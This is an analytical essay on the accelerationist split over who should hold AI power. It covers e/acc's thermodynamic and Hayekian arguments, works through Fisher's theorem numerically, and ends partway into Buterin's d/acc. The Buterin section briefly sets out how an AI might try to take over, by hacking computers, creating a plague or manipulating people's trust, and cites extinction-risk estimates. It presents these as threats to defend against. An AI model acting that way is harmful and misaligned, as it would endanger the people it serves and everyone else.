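# Open competition or American supremacy: the split within AI accelerationism

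## Accelerationism and the question of who should hold AI power

Accelerationism, as the AI industry now uses the word, is the view that people should develop artificial intelligence and other technology as fast as they can. It started as a half-joking movement on Twitter in 2022. Four years later its supporters included some of the best-connected investors in Silicon Valley. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the camps in the AI debate, lists two with considerable sway in the White House: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar". (Members of a violent far-right movement, who hope to hasten the collapse of society, use the same word for themselves. The technologists have no connection with them.)

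Accelerationists agree that AI should advance quickly but disagree about who should hold the power it brings. The decentralist strand wants AI capability spread among many competing developers and users, while the national-dominance strand wants the United States to hold a lasting industrial and military lead. For several years this disagreement mattered little because both groups wanted government to remove the same rules. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that by June 2026 the pro-AI movement was splintering in public over whether national security concerns outweigh the need to keep American AI companies ahead of Chinese ones.

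### What accelerationists agree on

Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* defines accelerationists as people who believe that humanity should expand AI's capabilities as quickly as possible, without government meddling or safety worries that they consider overhyped. They oppose AI safety, the field that studies the risks of developing AI too quickly, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Both the field and the movement draw on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back from an action that might do serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls the principle an enemy and blames it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale. Early accelerationists made the same point more mildly, arguing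 that people learn what a technology does only by using it.

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists new to the subject, groups accelerationists' worries into three kinds. The first is that delay means lives not saved and discoveries not made. The second is that governments could use AI regulation to build Orwellian control. The third is that established companies could use talk of safety to obtain regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped by the leading firms to keep competitors out. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, presses this last complaint hardest, arguing that small companies cannot absorb the costs of compliance.

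The argument from delay does not imply any view about who should hold power over AI. A new cancer drug saves the same patients whether one company discovered it or a thousand competed to, and whether or not the winner was American. Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, but even that claim does not settle who should build AI. The worries about government control and regulatory capture do include a view about power, which is that neither the state nor the incumbents should have too much of it. Rivalry with China is not one of these three arguments. It entered accelerationist thinking separately and supports a different conclusion about who should hold power.

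The founders of accelerationism have said repeatedly that they support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. One of them, who writes as bayeslord, called it valuable "reliability engineering", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. But they reject fear as the main guide to policy. Critics answer that the most vocal accelerationists also make their fortunes from AI. This is true of most of the investors concerned, though it does not show that their arguments are wrong.

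### From techno-capital to techno-optimism

The vocabulary comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick and in the 1990s helped to found its Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave music. Land's *Meltdown* begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity". In its story, trade pays for machines and machines speed up trade, faster and faster, until social order crumbles, markets begin to manufacture intelligence, and politics struggles to regain control. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* summarises the practical conclusion: capitalism has no alternative, so people should speed it up through deregulation and a smaller state instead of resisting it. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the label "accelerationism" later, in 2010, for a tendency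 he disliked in French philosophy of the 1970s. A left-wing branch soon adopted it, hoping to push technology beyond capitalism.

In Land's version of accelerationism, nobody holds the power, so it makes little sense to ask who should be in charge of AI. The process runs itself, and humans are at best carried along by it. He still held this view in 2025, when he told Sobchak that people do not control the current and can only move with it, and that the acceleration "isn't progress".

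Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (the name is a jab at effective altruism), kept Land's view of capitalism but was more optimistic about where it leads. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. He and the other founders had met in live audio discussions on Twitter. In a transcript of one such discussion, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he says they bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and the people he called hall monitors, who seek to control everyone else's lives. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published that July, set out the doctrine. It took over the phrase "technocapital singularity" and credited Land, in a footnote, with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. It also gave a reason to welcome the outcome, which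 Land had not done. Jezos and bayeslord argued that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture more energy, and that competitive markets find ways to do this better than any planner.

In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded a chip company, Extropic. The movement had no settled political alignment at the time. The New Atlantis describes an informal Twitter poll in which its followers split about evenly between left and right.

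Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger public. His manifesto of October 2023 takes the "techno-capital machine" from Land by name, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and lists Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Yet Andreessen reverses Land on the main point by insisting that the machine works for human beings. Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, argues in Aeon's *The No-Human Future* that the techno-optimists have misread Land, and he is plainly right. Their misreading raises the question of which people the machine works for, and Andreessen's manifesto contains two answers. In its section on markets he praises decentralisation, attacks monopolies and cartels, and holds that central planners can never know enough to run an economy. Further on, without treating this as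 a competing aim, he writes that America and its allies should be strong, that military strength flows from technological strength, and that democracies which fall behind in technology lose to their autocratic rivals.

### One holder of power or several

Whether they do compete depends on which actors one considers. Polarity is the number of actors that hold decisive power, which is one in a unipolar world and several in a multipolar world. Scholars of international relations apply the term to states, but one can also apply it to companies, or to citizens and their government. Power can be concentrated at one of these levels and spread out at another.

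Among firms, the issue is how many can build and sell the most capable systems. Training a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which taking part in society requires AI systems that a handful of corporations control. Decentralists usually propose open-weight models as the remedy. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so its developer cannot later withdraw it from those who hold a copy. But people mean different things by "spreading power". Gage, in *The AI Factions*, a field guide to AI politics, notes that "democratize AI" means open source and deregulation to Andreessen's firm, and public ownership to some of its critics.

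Counting model developers can also mislead, because a competitive market in models can depend on very few suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measured concentration in every layer on one index and found that it rises upstream, from the models to the inputs they need.

In 2025 only a few countries, including the United States and China, had companies able to train models at the largest scale. Governments' main instrument is the export control, which limits selling a technology to foreigners or giving them access to it. The United States has applied such controls to AI chips and, since June 2026, to AI models. These controls depend on the industry's concentration, because a state with jurisdiction over a central node in a global network can shut its adversaries out. The supply-chain study calls this a chokepoint effect. A supporter of American dominance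 may therefore defend concentration in chips as a strategic asset, while a decentralist dislikes it as a market problem.

Accelerationists discuss the relation between citizens and their government less evenly than other levels of power. Decentralists constantly warn that regulators could become censors, while those who want national supremacy tend to focus on what a rival state might do. But surveillance and automated administration strengthen any government that has them, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that democracies have increased their spending on AI surveillance too. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats people, the state, enterprises and AI itself as four separate holders of power, adds that states usually enlarge their authority in emergencies, through measures that bypass normal democratic checks. Its remedies include expiry dates for emergency AI systems and independent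 boards that can revoke their authorisation. An open-ended race with a foreign rival could serve as such an emergency for a long time.

Taking only firms and states, four combinations are possible:

| | Several countries with comparable AI power | The United States dominant |
|---|---|---|
| **Many competing firms** | Open competition everywhere | Open competition at home, supremacy abroad |
| **One firm, or very few** | Rival national champions | A single American champion or government project |

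The two strands could meet in the top right-hand cell. Somebody who wants a thousand American AI companies and no Chinese equal holds a consistent position, and both strands can support the resulting policies for their own reasons. One example is the campaign for federal preemption, which would have federal law override state AI laws. Decentralists can support it because they think it would spare small companies the expense of complying with fifty sets of rules, while supporters of American dominance think state laws slow the US in its race with China.

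The position is less stable than it looks, for two reasons. First, some policies change the number of powers both at home and abroad. A developer that publishes its weights to help American start-ups also gives them to Chinese laboratories, and a government that holds back a model to keep it from China also decides which Americans may use it. Second, competition may not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or company at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for instance by filing sweeping patents or by shaping regulation while it still has influence. In the extreme case, almost all power could end up with one country, one company or one person. If that is right, the American firm that wins the race for its country may leave little room for its American competitors.

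*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is safe in itself. Concentrated access can give a few organisations disproportionate authority, while diffusion may leave no one able to monitor dangerous capabilities. Much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold the decision-makers to account, and the number of competitors is a poor measure of that.

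### The people and the labels

Verdon is the clearest decentralist among the founders of e/acc. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also distrusts concentrated power but does not share Verdon's confidence in speed for its own sake. In 2023 he proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which would prioritise speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power. On the other side, Alex Karp, chief executive of the data and defence company Palantir, argues that Silicon Valley has a duty to use its talents to support the West's military strength. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became known in 2024 for a long essay series urging the United States to reach superintelligence before China. He had worked on AI safety and takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, so many accelerationists would hesitate to call him one.

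Very few accelerationists would call themselves decentralists or believers in national dominance. The two strands are an analyst's distinction, and other observers group people differently. Justen and Gage each put the pro-acceleration investors and officials in a single "Tech Right", which they contrast with the populist wing of Trump's coalition. Justen adds that fewer people identify as e/acc now than at the movement's peak in 2024. He also doubts that "China hawks" form a group at all, because nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China and people use that aim to justify opposite policies. Some want to deny China advanced chips, while the Tech Right would sell chips freely so that the world comes to depend on American technology.

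His doubt is fair. The idea of a single Tech Right describes the coalition well when its members are all fighting regulation. It is less useful for explaining why they disagree over whether the government may hold back an American model. In that dispute, their reasons for wanting AI to advance quickly matter. Even then, the same person often supports both open competition and American supremacy, as Andreessen did in 2023. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, invited Verdon onto his podcast and presented e/acc as the start of a cultural and technological renaissance in the West, a goal more tied to one part of the world than anything in Verdon's physics. Sacks warned in June 2026 against restricting access to America's most advanced models because he wants America to win the race with China.

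## The case for open competition, 2022–2023

The founders of e/acc wanted many developers to compete in AI because they believed that nature advances through competition. Guillaume Verdon, then anonymous as Beff Jezos, and bayeslord gave their reasons in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points they admitted to compiling quickly. The list begins with the physics of heat, moves on to evolution and capitalism, and ends by preferring markets to control from above. Andreessen used economics to argue for the same preference in October 2023. Both arguments rely on competition to keep power dispersed, but competition can also concentrate power in the hands of the winners.

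### From heat to capitalism

Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or sugar. After doing work, it ends up as heat in the surroundings, and total entropy, a measure of disorder, rises. Living things stay alive by taking in free energy and giving off heat. Jeremy England, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he did this work, saw a more general tendency, which he named dissipative adaptation. When an outside source keeps pushing energy into a collection of matter, the matter tends to absorb a lot of it, shed it as heat, and in the process fall into arrangements suited to the particular way the energy arrives. Verdon and bayeslord take this as their first premise and as their account of how life began.

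The mathematics comes from the fluctuation theorems, a family of results about small systems away from equilibrium. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published the version that England uses. Imagine filming the atoms of a system as they move from one arrangement to another and give off an amount of heat Q to surroundings at temperature T. Crooks compared the chance of that film with the chance of seeing it run backwards:

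P(backwards) / P(forwards) = exp(−Q / kT)

The constant k converts temperature into units of energy. If the system gives off heat of 10kT, the reverse process is about 22,000 times less likely than the forward one. Because this ratio depends exponentially on heat, small differences in heat make large differences in probability. Verdon and bayeslord have this in mind when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

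The founders derive the rest of history from this premise. They argue that life replicates because more copies consume free energy faster, which makes evolution a special case of dissipative adaptation. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since a creature that recognises patterns in its surroundings can find new resources within its own lifetime. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale. Creatures then form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources typically go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. In their view, capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too, as Land had thought, and e/acc aims to help it along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

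The argument so far does not depend on how many actors there are. A single world government that used as much energy as a thousand companies would satisfy every step. The preference for many actors comes from separate arguments about control.

### Variance against control

Verdon and bayeslord contrast "higher variance" markets with "top-down optimal control". Variance here means differences among companies, rules and technologies, some of which turn out better than others. They cite a theorem by the British statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher that a population improves faster the more its members differ in fitness. They argue that people in charge of a system try to reduce these differences because a uniform system is easier to control, and that the system then adapts more slowly.

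They also doubt that anyone could exercise such control well. Regulators can predict the first effect of a new rule and perhaps the reaction to it, but little beyond that. They see only part of the economy, and information loses accuracy as it travels up a hierarchy. Total surveillance would not solve the problem, because society is a chaotic system and any model of it simple enough for a person to understand would leave out too much. And if the person or office at the top of a hierarchy becomes corrupt, everyone below carries out the wrong instructions.

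The point about corruption is the best argument in the notes for spreading power, and it does not depend on physics. If a thousand developers work independently, a bad one does limited damage and the others carry on. This holds only if no single developer can do unlimited damage, an assumption that Vitalik Buterin questioned in November 2023.

The argument about understanding is weaker when applied to AI. Verdon and bayeslord object to planners who rely on models that humans can interpret, but an advanced AI system would not be limited to such models. A government or company with a good enough system might manage an economy in ways no person could follow. A defender of e/acc can answer that everyone else would have AI too, which would make the economy harder to predict. That answer holds only while the others have systems of similar strength, and whether they will is the point in dispute.

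The founders also treat companies and states unevenly. They class both as meta-organisms, and they accept hierarchies as part of a civilisation's intelligence as long as these keep adapting. Yet their examples of bad control are regulation and Chinese-style surveillance. A company that ran most of the world's frontier AI would have the same partial view as a state and the same exposure to corruption at the top. Government intervention can also preserve variety, as when a competition authority blocks a merger and keeps two firms from becoming one.

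In a side note, Verdon and bayeslord apply the argument to government. The investor Balaji Srinivasan had popularised the idea of the "network state", an online community that organises itself, acquires land and seeks recognition as a country. They imagine an archipelago of these, each governed in its own way, competing for members and capital until several good models emerge. This is the closest they come to describing a preferred political order, and its many centres of power leave no obvious place for American supremacy. But they do not explain why the competition should end with several models instead of one, and competition for members works only where people are free to leave. They also do not discuss the armies of existing states.

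### Andreessen's argument from markets

Andreessen makes a similar case without appealing to thermodynamics. In his manifesto he describes the market as a "discovery machine", an evolutionary process for finding out what people want and how to supply it. He relies mainly on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a central planner can never gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is local and short-lived. Prices make up for this. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know the cause. A planner would have to know the cause, the alternatives and every user's needs. Andreessen extends the argument to technology by praising local knowledge, variance and competition between ideas.

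He also argues, following the economist David Friedman, that people do things for others out of love, for money or under force. He says that love does not work on the scale of an economy and that force has failed, which leaves money. A seller who depends on willing buyers must improve or go out of business, whereas a monopoly can ignore what buyers want. He then makes a much stronger claim: "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels."

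The knowledge problem does not establish that claim. Hayek argued that a planner cannot replace a whole market, but a company can dominate one industry without planning the economy around it. It still buys electricity and hires engineers at market prices. The possibility that somebody else will enter the industry and do better keeps a dominant company in check. Where entry is cheap, Andreessen's claim is plausible. He writes that anyone with a positive attitude and a cheap laptop can contribute to technology. That is true of much software but not of training frontier models, where the cost of computing power keeps out nearly everyone.

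Andreessen replies that lasting monopolies come from government. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he warned that the big AI companies might obtain a state-protected cartel, and he later listed regulatory capture among the enemies of techno-optimism. Rules can have this effect, but removing them will not create more competition if the high cost of training alone is enough to keep rivals out.

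He also argues that concentration matters less than people think because inventors keep so little of what they create. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value and the rest goes to society. If this ratio holds for AI, most of the wealth will reach the public even if few companies build the models. But a company that kept only 2% of its model's value could still hold power by deciding who may use the model and on what terms.

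### Fisher's theorem in numbers

Andreessen writes that he believes in competition because he believes in evolution, and Verdon and bayeslord base their argument for variety on Fisher's theorem. A small example shows how selection affects the number of serious competitors.

Suppose two types of company start out equally common, and in each round the slower type grows by a factor of 1.1 and the faster type by 1.3. The mean growth factor, which biologists would call mean fitness, is 1.2. Each type is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. After one round the faster type's share is 0.5 × 1.3 / 1.2, about 54.2%, and the mean rises to about 1.208. The increase equals the variance divided by the starting mean, 0.01 / 1.2, or roughly 0.008.

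This is no coincidence. A type's new share is its old share multiplied by its growth factor and divided by the mean. The new mean is therefore the average of the squared growth factors divided by the old mean, and subtracting the old mean leaves the variance divided by the mean. Fisher's own version has no division because he worked in continuous time. In a model with separate generations one has to divide, as *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) points out. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

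| Rounds completed | Share of the faster type | Mean growth factor | Variance | Rise in the mean in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.200 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 54.2% | 1.208 | 0.0099 | 0.0082 |
| 10 | 84.2% | 1.268 | 0.0053 | 0.0042 |
| 20 | 96.6% | 1.293 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| 30 | 99.3% | 1.299 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

Selection uses up the variance it depends on. By round 30 one type has almost the whole market, and improvement has nearly stopped because there is hardly any variation left to select from. The slower type holds less than 1% of the total, even though it has grown to more than seventeen times its original size.

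Variety therefore has to come from something other than selection. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* makes the same point about genes. The theorem applies to an infinitely large population without mutation, and selection only gives more weight to the fitter of the existing options. Suppose that after round 30 a newcomer arrives with a growth factor of 1.5 and 1% of the market. The variance more than doubles, to about 0.0007, and the mean can start climbing again. After another 33 rounds the newcomer has more than half the market, and it eventually dominates as completely as its predecessor did. So even with innovation, this model produces one near-monopolist after another. Several strong competitors coexist only if newcomers keep arriving faster than the leader can take over.

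An accelerationist may be content with that. Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described how innovation keeps unseating dominant companies, is one of Andreessen's patron saints, and a temporary monopoly is less worrying than a permanent one. Verdon and bayeslord likewise say that people should maintain variance and the freedom to experiment, which suggests that they do not expect variance to persist on its own. Fisher's theorem gives a reason to want variance, but it does not guarantee that competition will supply it. Open-weight models could help by letting newcomers build on the leaders' work, but someone has to choose openness as a policy and defend it.

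The example also assumes that each type's growth factor doesn't depend on the other types, but real companies affect one another. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows that the change in mean fitness has two parts. One comes from the changing shares of the types and always equals the variance in fitness. The other comes from changes in the fitness of the types themselves and can be negative. Baez notes that variance causes change but may not cause progress. For example, honest firms might multiply by 1 + 0.4c and cheats by 1.1 + 0.4c, where c is the honest firms' share of the market. The cheats always grow faster, so they spread. Starting from equal shares, the mean growth factor falls from 1.25 towards 1.1 as the honest firms die out. There is variance throughout, yet both types end up growing more slowly than they did at the start.

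Fisher knew this. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), he meant his theorem to cover only the part of the change caused by selection, and he expected a deteriorating environment to offset much of it. For a company, the environment includes its rivals, and the theorem is compatible with either a takeover by one company or the survival of several. If a leading AI company's size brings it more data, customers and computing power, its advantage grows with its share and it takes over sooner than in the table. If small companies do better the rarer they are, for instance by serving needs that the leader neglects, several can survive indefinitely.

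The step from genes to companies is sound in itself. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) extends the same mathematics to learning and economics, still treating selection's contribution as a partial change with the context held fixed. In a market, that context is the cost of entry and the advantage that size gives the leader. These determine how many competitors remain, which is a problem for the founders of e/acc.

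### What England's results establish

England's work is serious physics, and the founders of e/acc did not invent its connection with life. His first result came in England (2012), *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which used the logic of Crooks's relation to show that a self-replicating system must give off a minimum amount of heat. That minimum depends on how fast the system grows, how durable it is and how much its internal entropy changes. He applied this to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. He estimated how unlikely it is for a new cell to turn back into food by calculating the chance that all of the roughly 1.6 billion bonds in its proteins would break spontaneously. The bacterium produced less than three times the minimum heat. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived the underlying relation from different assumptions and, in *Biology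 and nonequilibrium* (Ruelle, 2015), judged that the analysis rests on credible physical principles.

A minimum price tells nobody how much copying will take place. For that, Verdon and bayeslord cite a second paper. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, start a system in one state and ask which of two later states is more likely. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities has four parts:

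- An outcome is more likely if it is more disordered, meaning that more microscopic arrangements correspond to it.
- It is more likely if the return journey is easier, because a low barrier speeds up travel in both directions.
- It is more likely if the system gives off more heat, on average, on the way there.
- It is less likely if that heat varies a lot from one path to another.

Only the third part matches the slogan that the universe favours whatever dissipates most, and it applies when the other three are equal. Perunov and colleagues built a small model to isolate that part. A particle sits in the middle of three energy wells in a row. They make the left-hand well and its barrier oscillate, with the timing set so that returning to the middle is equally hard from either side. The oscillation repeatedly lowers the left-hand barrier, so the particle hops left more often than right, and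 only the leftward hops give off heat. In this model, the particle therefore tends to move in the direction that dissipates more. But they also note that a driven system can give off plenty of heat while cycling through the same states, so dissipation alone does not show that a system has made any net change.

The timing of the heat release also matters, because the theory favours states that a system reached by absorbing and shedding a lot of energy in the past. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) confirmed this for a simple quantum system, whose most adapted state was the one with the highest work absorption in its history. A system with such a history can still consume less energy afterwards. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, describes a simulated chemical mixture, studied by England and two colleagues, that absorbed energy, changed irreversibly and ended up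 in states less able to absorb work than the earlier ones. The founders of e/acc expect civilisation's energy use to keep growing, which England's theory allows but does not predict.

Later work has also weakened the link between heat and replication. Readers usually took England's 2012 result to mean that the heat a replicator gives off limits how fast it grows and decays. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) shows that no such general limit can exist. Kolchinsky considers a molecule X that copies itself by turning an ingredient A into another X. The exact reverse requires two copies of X to meet, so its rate increases with the square of the population, whereas ordinary decay is proportional to the population. X could also turn back into A without a partner, but thermodynamics ties that process to the spontaneous formation of X from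 A. If one dominates, so does the other, and X then forms mostly by itself rather than by copying. Real replicators, such as bacteria, decay into something other than their original ingredients. This decay is not the reverse of growth, so the heat of copying sets no useful limit on it.

Kolchinsky put the actual death rate of *E. coli* into England's inequality and got a minimum heat about 50 billion times smaller than England's estimate of the entropy the cell produces. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful to biologists. Kolchinsky's paper came out two years after the e/acc founders' notes, but an earlier one was available to them. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) found cases among molecular motors, body clocks and sensory systems in which giving off more energy made performance worse.

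The most detailed reply to e/acc's use of England is *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. It accepts England's derivation but disputes how much follows from it. The theory applies to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives energy from an outside source. The Earth is such a system, but as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole is not, which is a problem for e/acc's claims about the universe's will. Even where the theory applies, it is seldom enough to predict what will happen. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on bare soil or on a tree. Mercury has no life, yet it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth, because it is smaller but closer to the Sun. Predicting whether life will appear on a planet requires detailed knowledge of its chemistry, and acquiring that knowledge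 is most of the work of making the prediction.

A defender of e/acc can concede nearly all of this and reasonably fall back on natural selection. Perunov and colleagues write that the Darwinian and thermodynamic accounts of adaptation become the same when a system consists of replicators. If companies and states compete and copy what succeeds, selection will favour the effective ones regardless of the physics of sand dunes and snowflakes. But the argument for competition then depends on Fisher and Hayek, and thermodynamics adds little beyond grand language.

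### Many actors or one large one

Even if England's tendency were as strong and as general as Verdon and bayeslord believed, it would imply nothing about polarity, because none of the four parts of the formula counts actors. The physicists said explicitly that such counting comes from outside the physics. Perunov and colleagues remark that a whale, an algal bloom and a strand of DNA are all clumps of the same material, and that where one draws the line around an individual is somewhat arbitrary. England had earlier imagined asking a microbiologist to count the live bacteria in every possible arrangement of atoms, since the atoms alone do not determine where one bacterium stops and the next begins. The same is true of an economy, where a thousand companies and one company with a thousand departments could give off identical amounts of heat.

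If entropy is the measure of success, one large object can beat many smaller ones. The entropy of a black hole grows with the square of its mass, so two equal black holes that merge have twice as much entropy as they had apart, ignoring the small amount of mass lost as gravitational waves. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* uses this scaling to compare feeding a supply of nutrients to bacteria with throwing it into a black hole. For any realistic black hole formed from a star, the black hole option produces more entropy, however long the bacteria multiply, so someone who wanted only to maximise entropy would feed black holes rather than build civilisations.

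Verdon and bayeslord can fairly answer that they never wanted entropy alone. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also refers to converting free energy into "utility", and to life and intelligence as a very special state of matter that people should maintain. A black hole neither produces utility nor maintains life and intelligence. But utility is not a quantity in thermodynamics, so using it in the argument requires somebody to decide what is useful and to whom.

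Their other answer is that a single controller may do better for a while, but an adaptive system will outperform a static one over a long enough period. They do not estimate how long this would take. It could take longer than a human life, and a monopolist with advanced AI might use that time to prevent any adaptive rival from appearing. The monopolist might also adapt, by running many internal experiments and keeping the results, so the argument is strongest against a monopolist that is rigid as well as powerful.

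### Whether anyone should follow the universe

Readers almost immediately raised the is-ought objection against e/acc, which philosophers have made since David Hume in the eighteenth century: a description of how things are does not by itself show how they ought to be. One commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wishes to recycle her nitrogen and phosphorus for younger living things. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that infants also used to die regularly of natural causes, and people saw no reason to accept it. The essay also points out that someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to follow the thermodynamic bias, it cannot be very strong, and if they cannot, they do not need a movement to urge them on.

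The notes contain two possible replies. One is that groups that use higher intelligence will gain resources and displace those that do not, so refusing to accelerate amounts to choosing to lose. This warning may be right, and it gives a company or country that wants to survive a reason to keep up, but it does not show that the result will be good. It also does not specifically support open competition. States are meta-organisms too on this theory, so an American official could take the same warning as a reason to make sure that the United States wins.

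The other reply starts from something people already value. Verdon and bayeslord write that *in order to* maintain life and intelligence, humanity should seek new sources of energy beyond the Earth. The duty now depends on wanting life and intelligence to continue, not on physics alone. Most people do want that, but many of them have human life in mind. The founders say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology and that consciousness will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. They dismiss the worry that intelligent machines might lack consciousness, claiming without evidence that unconscious ones would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. A future with thousands of competing AI systems and no people could satisfy everything the founders call for in the notes, and it would be multipolar, but it would not reassure many supporters of open competition.

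Andreessen avoids the objection more easily because he argues from human welfare throughout and doesn't need to appeal to a will of the universe. For him, markets are good because they lift people out of poverty, and technology is good because it cures diseases and lowers prices. But this makes open competition a means to an end, and he should give it up if something else served people better. He already names another means to the same end in his manifesto's passage on American strength.

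## Buterin's objection and his debate with Verdon, 2023–2026

Vitalik Buterin wants technology to advance quickly, but he doubts that speed and competition alone will keep power in many hands. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he answered it with a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) presented as the latest sign of his influence outside cryptocurrency. Buterin (2023) argues that people have to choose the direction of technology as well as its speed, because the pursuit of profit will not find the right direction automatically. He named his alternative d/acc, for defensive accelerationism, and has since extended it in a second essay and defended it in a debate with Guillaume Verdon.

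### Where Buterin leaves e/acc

Buterin sounds like Andreessen on most technologies. He shows a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the world wars and the Spanish flu are dips in a long rise, and writes that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. He criticises regulators for holding up Covid tests and vaccines.

Buterin makes an exception for AI. He argues that a nuclear war or an engineered plague would probably leave survivors, but an AI more intelligent than people might kill everyone. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10% on average.

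This removes the assumption, which Verdon and bayeslord needed, that one bad developer among a thousand can do only limited damage. If each of a thousand developers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing something that kills everybody, the chance that at least one does so within the year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With only one such developer, the chance would be 0.1%.

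On these numbers, a single AI project looks much safer, and some people who worry about extinction have proposed one. Buterin rejects this because the project's owners could then rule everyone else, and he would instead lower the risk from each developer. If better defences made each developer a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe, the combined risk from all thousand would fall to about 1%.

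### Offence, defence and Swiss mountains

Buterin sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them. He uses "attack" to mean any act against people's interests that they feel they must respond to. Easy defence saves lives and property, but he cares as much about its effect on government. His example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum. Its mountains make it hard to invade, which helped such a loosely governed country survive among large neighbours. The open steppes of Eurasia offered no such protection, and he calls them the opposite of a political utopia.

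In his second essay, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) argues that groups fight until the strongest rules the rest when attacking is easy, but that small groups can refuse to submit and can cooperate on terms they like when defending is easy. Anyone who wants decentralised power should therefore want defence to be easy. He adds the condition that the defence must not give more power to a central authority. Air filters in schools and offices would meet this condition, but government tracking of every citizen's movements would not, though it might stop an epidemic.

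Medieval castles complicate the Swiss example. They favoured defence and kept kings weak, but they also protected lords from their own peasants. Easy defence spreads power among those who can afford the defences. Buterin's condition partly addresses this, since he prefers tools that ordinary people can own.

His list of such tools has four parts:

| Kind of defence | Threat | Buterin's examples |
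|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, broken supply chains | Resilient local infrastructure, satellite internet of the kind Ukraine has used |
| Biological | Natural or engineered epidemics | Air filtering, early detection, faster vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking and theft | More secure software, cryptography, blockchains |
| Information | Scams and misinformation | Community Notes, prediction markets |

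Cyber defence differs from information defence because reasonable people agree on who the attacker is when somebody steals a password, but often disagree about who is spreading misinformation. Buterin therefore likes methods that do not appoint a judge of truth, such as Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. It shows a note beneath a post only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

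In cryptography, Buterin most emphasizes zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a statement without revealing anything else. A woman could prove that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth. Websites could then keep out children or automated accounts without keeping a list of everyone who visits.

The second essay applies the list to AI. An AI trying to take over might hack the world's computers, create a plague or persuade people to trust it and distrust each other. Cyber, biological and information defences each block one of these routes. They also help against human attackers, so much of d/acc's work would be worth doing even if fears about AI proved mistaken.

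### Against a single project, and against betting on America

Buterin dislikes the idea of a single AI project partly because of how people react to it. He ran nine polls across three platforms, asking whether respondents would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised by one group or delayed by ten years for everyone. The proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, and delay won every time. The samples were small and drawn from his own followers, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They suggest, though, that people who like technology would rather wait than let one group control a dangerous technology.

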